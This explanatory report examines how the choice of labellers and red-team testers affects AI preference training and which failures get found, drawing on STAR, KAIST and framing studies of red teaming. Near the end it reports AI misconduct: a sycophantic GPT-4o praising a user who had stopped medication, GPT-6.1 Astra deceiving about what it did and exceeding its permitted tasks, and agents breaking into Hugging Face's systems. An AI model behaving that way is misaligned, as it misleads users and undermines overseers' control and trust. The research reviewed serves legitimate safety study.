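Majority voting was also unusually weak in this study. Each answer had about three raters, who chose among five ratings. If they gave 1, 3 and 5, there was no majority, so the researchers picked one of the three ratings at random. This may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. It would be much less noisy with ten raters and a yes-or-no question.

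The experiment supports using all the ratings a company has paid for. It doesn't show that minority views influenced the model, because the researchers measured only how much toxicity fell. They could have checked by asking the outvoted raters to compare the two models.

Even when the training data include every vote, the model's answers may not reflect the split. If ten labellers divide 6 to 4 between two answers, training on all their votes gives a reward gap of 0.41. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would choose the more popular answer about 98% of the time.

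The rating scale and the training method also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the same ratings were converted to yes or no. The yes-or-no version also had less data because it left out neutral ratings. The researchers also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to a prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. That difference is about four times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

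### Preferences on subjects nobody rated

Ali and colleagues' models changed in the same quality that the raters had judged. Labellers' preferences might also spread to unrelated subjects. If a model learned Chilean views on trade policy from Chilean labellers' choices between holiday plans, a company checking the labels would find nothing political in them.

Two researchers tested for this kind of transfer in an informal experiment, which they described online without peer review. They used PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings, and kept only ratings of neutral conversations by people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on about 600 preference pairs. They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

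The study found no reliable transfer of opinions. The American and British models matched their own country's opinions slightly better than other countries', but the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, and all four results could be due to chance. The models' styles differed slightly. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks, but a classifier given 22 features of style could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

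The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because the model was tiny and had few training examples. The style differences are also doubtful, because only one person in PRISM rated the answers to each prompt, so the countries' training data differed in subject matter as well as in raters.

### The dispute over "delve"

The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT had picked up words like "delve" from labellers in countries such as Nigeria, where such words might be more common in everyday English. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, probably because scientists were writing with ChatGPT.

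In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words of this kind and looked for them in texts from different varieties of English. They found no variety in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most varieties had samples of only about a million words. A word can be twice as common in one country as in another and still hardly appear in samples that small.

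One study measured how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted the text of abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The basic version, trained only to predict text, did slightly worse on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human ones. The chat version, which had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, did considerably better on ChatGPT's. Something in those later stages probably makes the model favour ChatGPT's style, but the comparison can't separate the effect of labellers' preferences from that of the example answers used in fine-tuning.

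Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspect words. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference, but they tended to prefer the alternative when an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts. The basic version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version trained on preferences and instructions used it 51.4 times. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, with many words like "nuanced" in one abstract and few in the other. To imitate a company's labelling pool, they recruited 400 people from Africa and Southeast Asia. After excluding nearly half for carelessness or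 haste, they found that the rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

If the preference is real, training could magnify it. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a 52.4% preference would lead a model to choose the wordier of two abstracts about 72% of the time. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the reported tests suggest. The main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, but the reported test compares the result with zero instead of 50%. The standard error in that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If there were no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly one time in eight.

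The experiment also does not show that the raters' background explains their preference, because Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. They say the cause remains open. Labellers tend to be young, and nearly all these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so age could matter more than country. Hurried labellers might also take an impressive word as a sign of quality, wherever they live. Giving the same pairs to people in Lagos and London, with and without time pressure, would help separate these explanations.

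### Recruiting more widely

The obvious correction for a narrow pool is to recruit a broader one. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was a major attempt at this. In 2025 a team mostly from Meta followed it with Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare with PRISM and with Anthropic's 2022 data:

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
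|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Parts balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | United States and Britain | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Labellers per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment's labellers earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They chose among four answers at a time and explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. Some prompts have judgements from at least ten people, so researchers can see how opinion divides on those prompts.

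The labellers still came through a data-labelling platform, so people who would never join one are missing. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling the balanced parts representative. A pool can match a country's mix of ages, genders and ethnicities but differ from it in education, religion or spare time.

### When all the answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative pool of labellers can choose only among the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer is secular, religious labellers can pick the one they dislike least, but the model can't learn from their choices that they wanted a religious reply. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison gives information only about the difference between the scores of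 the two answers compared.

To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four answers. One was an ordinary answer from Llama, two reflected opposite values, and one was balanced between them. The opposite values came mostly from the World Values Survey's two scales. In every country, people's preferences among the answers varied widely.

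The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer.

Companies usually generate the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times. When the researchers drew sets of four this way, on average only 15% contained at least one answer with traditional values. If every prompt were alike, about 4% of single answers would be traditional. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help, since it can change the wording without changing the values.

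Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

Researchers tested how the variety of answers shown to a labeller affects training. They used prompts from the PRISM dataset with three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o acted as a labeller who always preferred a particular value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the versions from before fine-tuning only about half the time, which suggests that training taught them almost nothing about the value. Models fine-tuned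 on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

The simulated labeller always pursued the same value, so training with the ordinary answers can't have failed because the pool lacked diversity or because labellers disagreed. This is good evidence that varied answers matter. The exact win rates are less reliable, because GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, and it made mistakes on roughly 14% to 22% of a hand-labelled test. The experiment also can't show how much a model would gain from the real people's choices in Community Alignment. A model's idea of a traditional answer may be a caricature that traditional labellers would rightly reject.

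The measured influence of the labeller pool could also depend on how researchers produce the answers being labelled. Ali and colleagues asked their model to answer as a believer in patriarchy and as someone promoting equality, which gave men and women plenty to disagree about. Ordinary preference data may contain far fewer such contrasts, so changing who labels it might have less effect than it did in that study.

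Even with a broad pool and varied answers, a company has to decide what to do when people want different things. In the accent-joke example, suppose the public is 70% group A and 30% group B. A pool with the same proportions would produce a model that tells the joke only 7% of the time, although most of the public mildly prefers it. A company might accept this because group B dislikes the joke much more than group A likes it. It could also tailor answers to the user, but the model would then have to know or guess which users have the accent. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per labeller, enough to start studying how to tailor answers.

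## How the choice of testers affects which failures are found

When labellers disagree, a company usually uses the majority's label, so a few people with an unusual view have little effect. But if one tester out of 20 gets a model to abuse a user, the company learns that the model can do it. A few unusual testers can therefore matter far more than a few unusual labellers.

### The detection formula

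The chance that a team finds a particular failure is one minus the chance that every tester misses it:

*P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

Here *p₁* is the first tester's chance of finding the failure, so *1 − p₁* is that tester's chance of missing it, and so on for all *n* testers.

Suppose a model mocks users who write in a certain regional dialect. None of the company's 20 testers speaks the dialect, and each has a 1% chance of coming across the failure (all the numbers here are invented). The team has an 18% chance of finding it, because the chance that all 20 testers miss it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the company replaces four of the testers with dialect speakers who each have a 30% chance, the team's chance rises to 80%. With only testers like the original 20, the company would need about 158 of them to reach 80%.

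Replacing original testers with dialect speakers could make the team worse at finding other failures. Suppose the model also makes dangerous errors in spreadsheets. Each original tester might have a 10% chance of finding them, and each dialect speaker only 1%.

| Team | Finds the dialect failure | Finds the spreadsheet failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 original testers | 18% | 88% |
| 19 original testers, 1 dialect speaker | 42% | 87% |
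| 16 original testers, 4 dialect speakers | 80% | 82% |
| 10 original testers, 10 dialect speakers | 97% | 68% |
| 20 dialect speakers | Over 99.9% | 18% |

Replacing the first few testers with dialect speakers greatly improves the team's ability to find dialect failures. It only slightly reduces the team's ability to find spreadsheet failures, because 16 people are still enough to find most of them. Each further replacement improves dialect coverage less and reduces spreadsheet coverage more.

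The benefit depends on how much better the newcomers are at finding the failure. If the four dialect speakers each had a 3% chance of finding it instead of 30%, the team would find it only 25% of the time. To find a failure, a tester has to think of looking for it, get the model to produce it and recognise it as a failure. A tester's background could help with any of these steps, and researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

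### When testers miss the same things

The formula assumes that testers are independent, meaning that one tester's miss doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption is doubtful for testers who trained in the same field and read the same news.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that something has drawn the original testers' attention to the dialect, and in that case each has a 10% chance of finding the failure. Otherwise, none of them thinks to test it. Each tester still has a 1% chance overall, but the team of 20 now finds the failure only 9% of the time instead of 18%. A team of 100 such people would find it 10% of the time, compared with 63% if their chances were independent. Hiring more of them could never raise the figure above 10%.

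A field experiment with about 400 programmers suggests that people from similar backgrounds make similar mistakes. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each programmer to build an algorithm that predicted people's maths test scores from biographical details like those in a job application. About four-fifths of the programmers were taking a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm made predictions for the same 20,000 people, whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

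"Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?" found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or programmers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased algorithms. But programmers from the same demographic group tended to make errors on the same people, most clearly when grouped by gender. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, which left much of their error in place.

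So mixed teams did better because their members made different mistakes, although no group was better at avoiding bias. The same could be true of testers. If two testers each have a 30% chance of finding a failure, at least one of them will find it 51% of the time if their results are independent, but only 30% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about testing, though, because predicting a maths score is very different from noticing that a chatbot has insulted someone. Only about 5% of the programmers were Black or Latino, so the results also provide little evidence about those groups.

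### Who tested GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test early versions, and eventually recruited more than 50. Their fields included fairness, disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, law and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier AI systems had shown problems in them and partly because users were becoming interested in them.

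OpenAI chose people for their research or experience in these areas. It acknowledged that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding people favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

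A team like this could easily violate the independence assumption. Fifty experts who hear about the same risks from the same colleagues may find little more than the first ten would. But OpenAI was giving its judgement rather than reporting a measurement, since it had no second team, recruited differently, whose findings it could compare.

The choice of experts affected which versions of GPT-4 the system card covers. Experts found it hard to get useful results from the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, so OpenAI concentrated on two versions it had trained further.

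Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher on the team, wrote prompts in English and Farsi to test the model for gender, racial and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions of the model. A chemist on the same team might not have thought to ask about head coverings, but one example can't show how often a tester's background makes this kind of difference.

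### Attacking and rating in the STAR study

Demographic matching could help because members of a group may be better at getting a model to produce material that harms the group, or better at recognising such material. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tested both possibilities at Google DeepMind.

In January 2024, a group of 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models, trying to make it break its content rules. Software generated instructions for each conversation, specifying which rule to target and how hard to push. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The researchers assigned half the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. Two people rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations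 and gave another rating.

Raters normally belonged to the targeted group too, but the researchers deliberately gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

| What the researchers measured | Group members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the rule named in the instructions | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech conversations that raters judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | Under 0.01 |
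| Stereotype conversations that raters judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both kinds of conversation together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if matching made no difference. Matched attackers did not do significantly better than outsiders by the usual standard of 0.05. Matched raters flagged more conversations, but the difference was clear only for hate speech.

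Matching attackers to the group they target could still be useful despite this result. Judging by the p-value, the margin of error on the first gap is about 6 percentage points either way, so group members could be anywhere from 3 points better than outsiders to 9 points worse. The instructions also told every attacker which group to target, so outsiders didn't have to think of testing for stereotypes about Hispanic women, for example, on their own. The experiment therefore measured how well people attack once they know what to look for, but in open-ended testing, background might matter most in deciding where to look.

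The gap between raters is modest, and its exact size is uncertain. Weidinger and colleagues put the outsiders' combined figure at 30% in the text, but their tables show 39% and 38%. Even those figures look slightly too low, because a combined rate should fall between the rates for hate speech and stereotypes, both about 41%. The reported test also appears to ignore which ratings came from the same person, as the original POPQUORN analysis did, so the difference may be less certain than it looks.

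Raters' explanations help show why they differed. Group members more often objected when the model referred to the group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. They were also more likely to accept an answer because it contained a disclaimer. Each group therefore objected to some things that the other tended to accept, which is a reason to include both.

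If the ratings are taken at face value, a group member is about 1.15 times as likely as an outsider to recognise a failure. In the dialect example, the newcomers were 30 times as likely to find the failure. STAR provides no evidence of an advantage that large in attacking or rating, and it didn't test who would think of the problem unprompted.

### Testing a stereotype about oneself

A study at KAIST, a South Korean university, examined how people experience testing models for prejudice against their own group (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*). The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans sometimes call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and people who attended them can face prejudice at work, in dating and in marriage. Outsiders may overlook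 this prejudice because it seems to reward merit.

Each participant had 20 minutes of training and 45 minutes to draw out stereotypes about *jibangdae* from a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

Participants drew on their own experiences and those of people they knew. One worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he based a test on how those parents might talk. Several said they thought of follow-up questions because they recognised the feeling an answer gave them.

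They also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. Their most common objection, raised 35 times, was that an answer implicitly assumed regional universities or their students were inferior. In 27 cases, the model described real inequality as a fixed fact. Participants consistently considered it harmful when a model treated discrimination as something for them to overcome on their own. STAR's matched raters were also quicker to object to indirect harm.

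The participants' distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation during the session. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their own self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of them described feeling her heart pound and passively accepting what the model said. Another participant said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

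Most testers were positive about the experience and willing to take part again. Fourteen wanted more time. Some felt both proud and hurt when a test succeeded, and others were comforted when a model refused to insult them.

Kim and colleagues excluded seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, monitored everyone for distress, and offered a meditation break and information about free counselling. A company that recruited people from stigmatised groups without these precautions might do more harm. However, the study had no comparison group, so its results don't separate the effect of seeing prejudice against oneself from that of spending 45 minutes on any offensive material.

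The study also can't show that insiders found more failures than outsiders would have, because it didn't give graduates of elite Seoul universities the same 45 minutes and training. Participants were convinced that their experience gave them an advantage, and one said that people without it couldn't ask deeper questions. Participants also judged their own success, so a high success rate could reflect skill at attacking, strict judgement or both. Kim and colleagues call for a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders.

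If matching testers to the targeted group mainly helps them recognise harm, as STAR suggests, a company could have outsiders write the attacks and ask group members only to judge the results. Group members would then not have to invent insults about themselves, although they would still have to read them.

### Gaps in language coverage

Language is the clearest example of why the choice of testers matters. A tester who can't read Korean has almost no chance of noticing that a Korean answer is insulting. Machine translation may help, but translating a term like *jibangdae* as "regional university" loses its contempt.

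STAR's testers all lived in the United States and worked only in English. Weidinger and colleagues warned that most red teaming focused on English, which leaves out many groups and their languages. Fixed test sets may have the same limitation. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) list a narrow focus on English among the criticisms of AI benchmarks. They recommend adding red teaming and field tests that reflect how people use a system in practice.

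OpenAI recruited more broadly for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. Ten people took part in the first phase of testing, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two.

This is a big change from the GPT-4 team, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI tested each language. A tester who speaks Swahili may still spend the whole exercise working in English. With 45 languages and little more than 100 people, some languages probably had only one or two speakers. If each speaker had a 30% chance of finding a given failure, two would have a 51% chance between them, and it would take seven to get above 90%. The system card lists "multilingual observations" among more than a dozen subjects that the testers covered, but it doesn't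 give the number of hours or conversations in each language.

Testers can also speak a language without knowing every community that uses it. The KAIST participants spoke the same language as everyone in Seoul, including the people who look down on them. A company could hire all its Korean testers from elite universities and honestly report that it had covered Korean.

### Instructions as a rival explanation

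Testers may miss a failure because nobody asked them to look for it. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of STAR conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that had more open-ended instructions. One was Anthropic's red teaming, published in 2022, and the other was a public contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in 2023. They added conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved in an undesirable way, then sorted everything into 20 groups by similarity. Five of the groups show how far the focus varied:

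| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Account passwords and security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | None | 13% |

STAR's testers concentrated on bias, which was the aim of their instructions. The testers with open-ended instructions concentrated on different subjects, and their coverage was no more even. Testers in all three exercises spent little time on advice or software, which together made up over 40% of the conversations that users flagged.

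Some of that mismatch is reasonable. Users may flag an answer for being useless rather than dangerous, and STAR's testers couldn't upload images. The exercises also differed in their testers, models and rules, so the table can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the people.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the instructions by using a language model as the tester. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions ran from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what counted as harmful, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

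The experiment used instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, the AI security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for every combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For example, the least detailed instructions might name only physical harm, the next level would narrow this to loss of life, and the most detailed would add one specific danger.

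The same model then used each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models, including the attacking model itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each had succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high detail about the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
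| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. Attacks became steadily less successful as the instructions became more specific about autonomy or physical harm, but for psychological harm they were most successful at the most specific level. The researchers found the same main patterns when they used a more powerful model as the attacker or the target.

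The results for detail are the most reliable, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Whether instructions had examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five exercises they came from. The averages suggest that only two of the five included examples, so the 7-point gap is between those two exercises' instructions and the other three's, and any other difference between the two groups could explain it. The result for length probably has the same weakness, because the rewriting left most of the original text in place. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may partly reflect other differences between the original instructions.

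Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. That is enough to mislead someone comparing two companies' results without knowing what instructions the testers had.

However, a tester can have a high success rate without finding many different failures. A tester who triggers the same failure in all 100 attempts scores higher than one who finds ten different failures, once each, in 100 attempts. The detection formula is about whether anyone finds a particular failure, and the study's success rates don't measure that.

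The experiment also cannot show whether instructions matter more than people, because the attackers were models and the researchers kept expertise fixed throughout. A person may ignore a bad instruction or use experience to fill in what it leaves out. Comparing the 7-point gap for examples with STAR's small differences between human attackers therefore does not show that instructions matter more.

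Cowgill and colleagues randomised the guidance they gave to programmers, who were building algorithms rather than testing chatbots. A reminder that algorithms can be biased made the algorithms' predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but didn't make them less biased. Some programmers also received a technical guide. Those who understood it reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who had received only the reminder. Detailed instructions may therefore help only if the company has chosen people who can use them.

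Good instructions could, in principle, help as much as new testers. In the dialect example, an instruction that raised each of the 20 original testers' chance of finding the failure from 1% to 8% would give the team an 81% chance of finding it, slightly higher than if it hired four dialect speakers. But whoever writes the instruction has to know that the dialect is worth testing. Several KAIST participants said the general examples they received would have been more useful if they had dealt with *jibangdae* specifically, and people who have faced that prejudice are well placed to write such examples. Even with those examples, an outsider could get an insulting answer and not recognise it as insulting.

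## What happens to what testers report

A tester who recognises a failure still has to persuade the company to act on it. The company has to record the observation, decide how serious it is, weigh it against test scores and user data that may conflict with it, and then decide whether to delay the release. Companies rarely describe these steps in public. OpenAI did so in 2025, after it released a version of ChatGPT that some of its own testers had doubts about.

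### How OpenAI reviewed an update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

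The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | Who or what did the judging | What OpenAI wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions | Is the model good at maths, coding and chat, and generally useful? |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers | Does it feel helpful, respectful and true to the company's principles? |
| Safety evaluations | Tests with a minimum standard | Mainly, could a malicious user do direct harm with it? |
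| Small user trial | A small number of ChatGPT users | Do people rate it highly, prefer it and keep using it? |

OpenAI also used red teamers, but only for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

How seriously OpenAI took a problem depended largely on which check found it. A model that failed a safety evaluation could not launch. OpenAI used tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly stop a release. OpenAI describes no report form or severity scale for the spot checks, which relied on "judgment and taste". A designer who disliked the model's manner could say so, but no rule set how much that counted.

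### What the testers noticed

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and others said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the user trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective remarks, but decided to launch it because of the trial results.

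OpenAI spent the two days after the launch watching how people used the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers. The trial also had a specific weakness, because it judged the updated model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would therefore do well in the trial.

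As an invented example, suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, and 95% of the sound updates do well in a user trial.

| Evidence about an update | Chance that it is faulty |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| Testers are uneasy | 14% |
| Testers are uneasy, but users like it, in a trial that 90% of faulty updates pass | 13% |
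| Testers are uneasy, but users like it, in a trial that 10% of faulty updates pass | 2% |

A good trial result should override the testers' unease only if the trial could have detected the fault. Users' approval offers almost no reassurance when the fault is something they enjoy.

The example also shows why a company might hesitate to act on a feeling. If 13% of such updates are faulty, cancelling them all would throw away almost seven sound updates for each faulty one. But a company can also delay a release and investigate. OpenAI already had researchers working on related subjects, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A few days of testing for flattery would have been far less disruptive than cancelling the update.

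### People, tests or the decision rule

OpenAI's account documents the decision rule better than any other part of this failure. The company had a warning from its testers and chose to discount it. Different testers who reported the same vague unease would also have been overruled.

OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic. Georgetown Law lists public sets of test questions on sycophancy that companies can use. Such a test might have caught the problem regardless of who the testers were.

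The evidence about the choice of people is much weaker. The spot-checkers were designers who had absorbed the Model Spec, so OpenAI had picked them to extend its own judgement. That was the right standard for this failure, since the Model Spec prohibits the behaviour. But they may have tried the wrong conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. A psychiatric nurse might have started by pretending to be a patient who had stopped taking medication, but this is a guess, because nobody gave the update to a team of nurses.

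Testers' backgrounds could also affect how persuasive their reports are. A report that the model "felt off" gives a manager little evidence to weigh against a successful trial. A transcript in which the model congratulates someone on abandoning treatment is much harder to dismiss, and a tester who knows where the risks are is more likely to produce one.

A Georgetown Law brief suggests other causes. OpenAI had lost many safety staff during the previous year, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Either could have mattered, but neither the brief nor the Financial Times ties the cuts to this update. The brief also does not establish who authorised the release or what internal reports on sycophancy existed.

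OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when a user trial looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The volunteers would be a biased sample, because people who sign up to try unfinished software are probably not typical of those who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. Georgetown Law found that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

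### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI's internal results did stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

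The model was better in other ways. It was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A model that persists may also be more likely to push past a limit, although the press reports don't establish this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

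The GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra cases differ in too many ways to show that OpenAI learned its lesson from the first. Astra's faults were measurable, so nobody had to choose between a good score and a colleague's feeling about the model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name.

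OpenAI's circumstances had changed too. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave the company more reason to avoid a model that exceeded its authority. It had already added a check at an earlier stage. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch, even just before its annual developer conference, when a model does worse on a danger the company already measures. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an unexpected failure that one tester noticed and no test covered. Press accounts mention both researchers flagging the behaviour and poor evaluation results, but don't separate what people noticed from what automated tests detected.

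### Who leaves and who speaks up

Internal testers work for the company whose launch they may delay. If the testers who object most are also the most likely to leave, the team gradually becomes more agreeable, even if no one selects testers for agreeableness.

According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" safety team in May 2024, and nearly half the company's researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI reportedly left in the following months. One of the team's leaders wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the number of departures doesn't show how the judgements of those who left differed from those of the people who stayed. To measure that, a company would need to compare the two groups' past reports on the same models, including how often each recommended delay.

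Distress might also drive testers away. The KAIST study by Kim and colleagues measured strain in volunteers, who had no job to quit, so it does not show whether distress makes testers leave. Employees who test models every day might get used to the material, or the most affected might ask for other work. If those people were also the quickest to recognise harm, the team would lose some of its best testers.

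People can also stay at a company but say less. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

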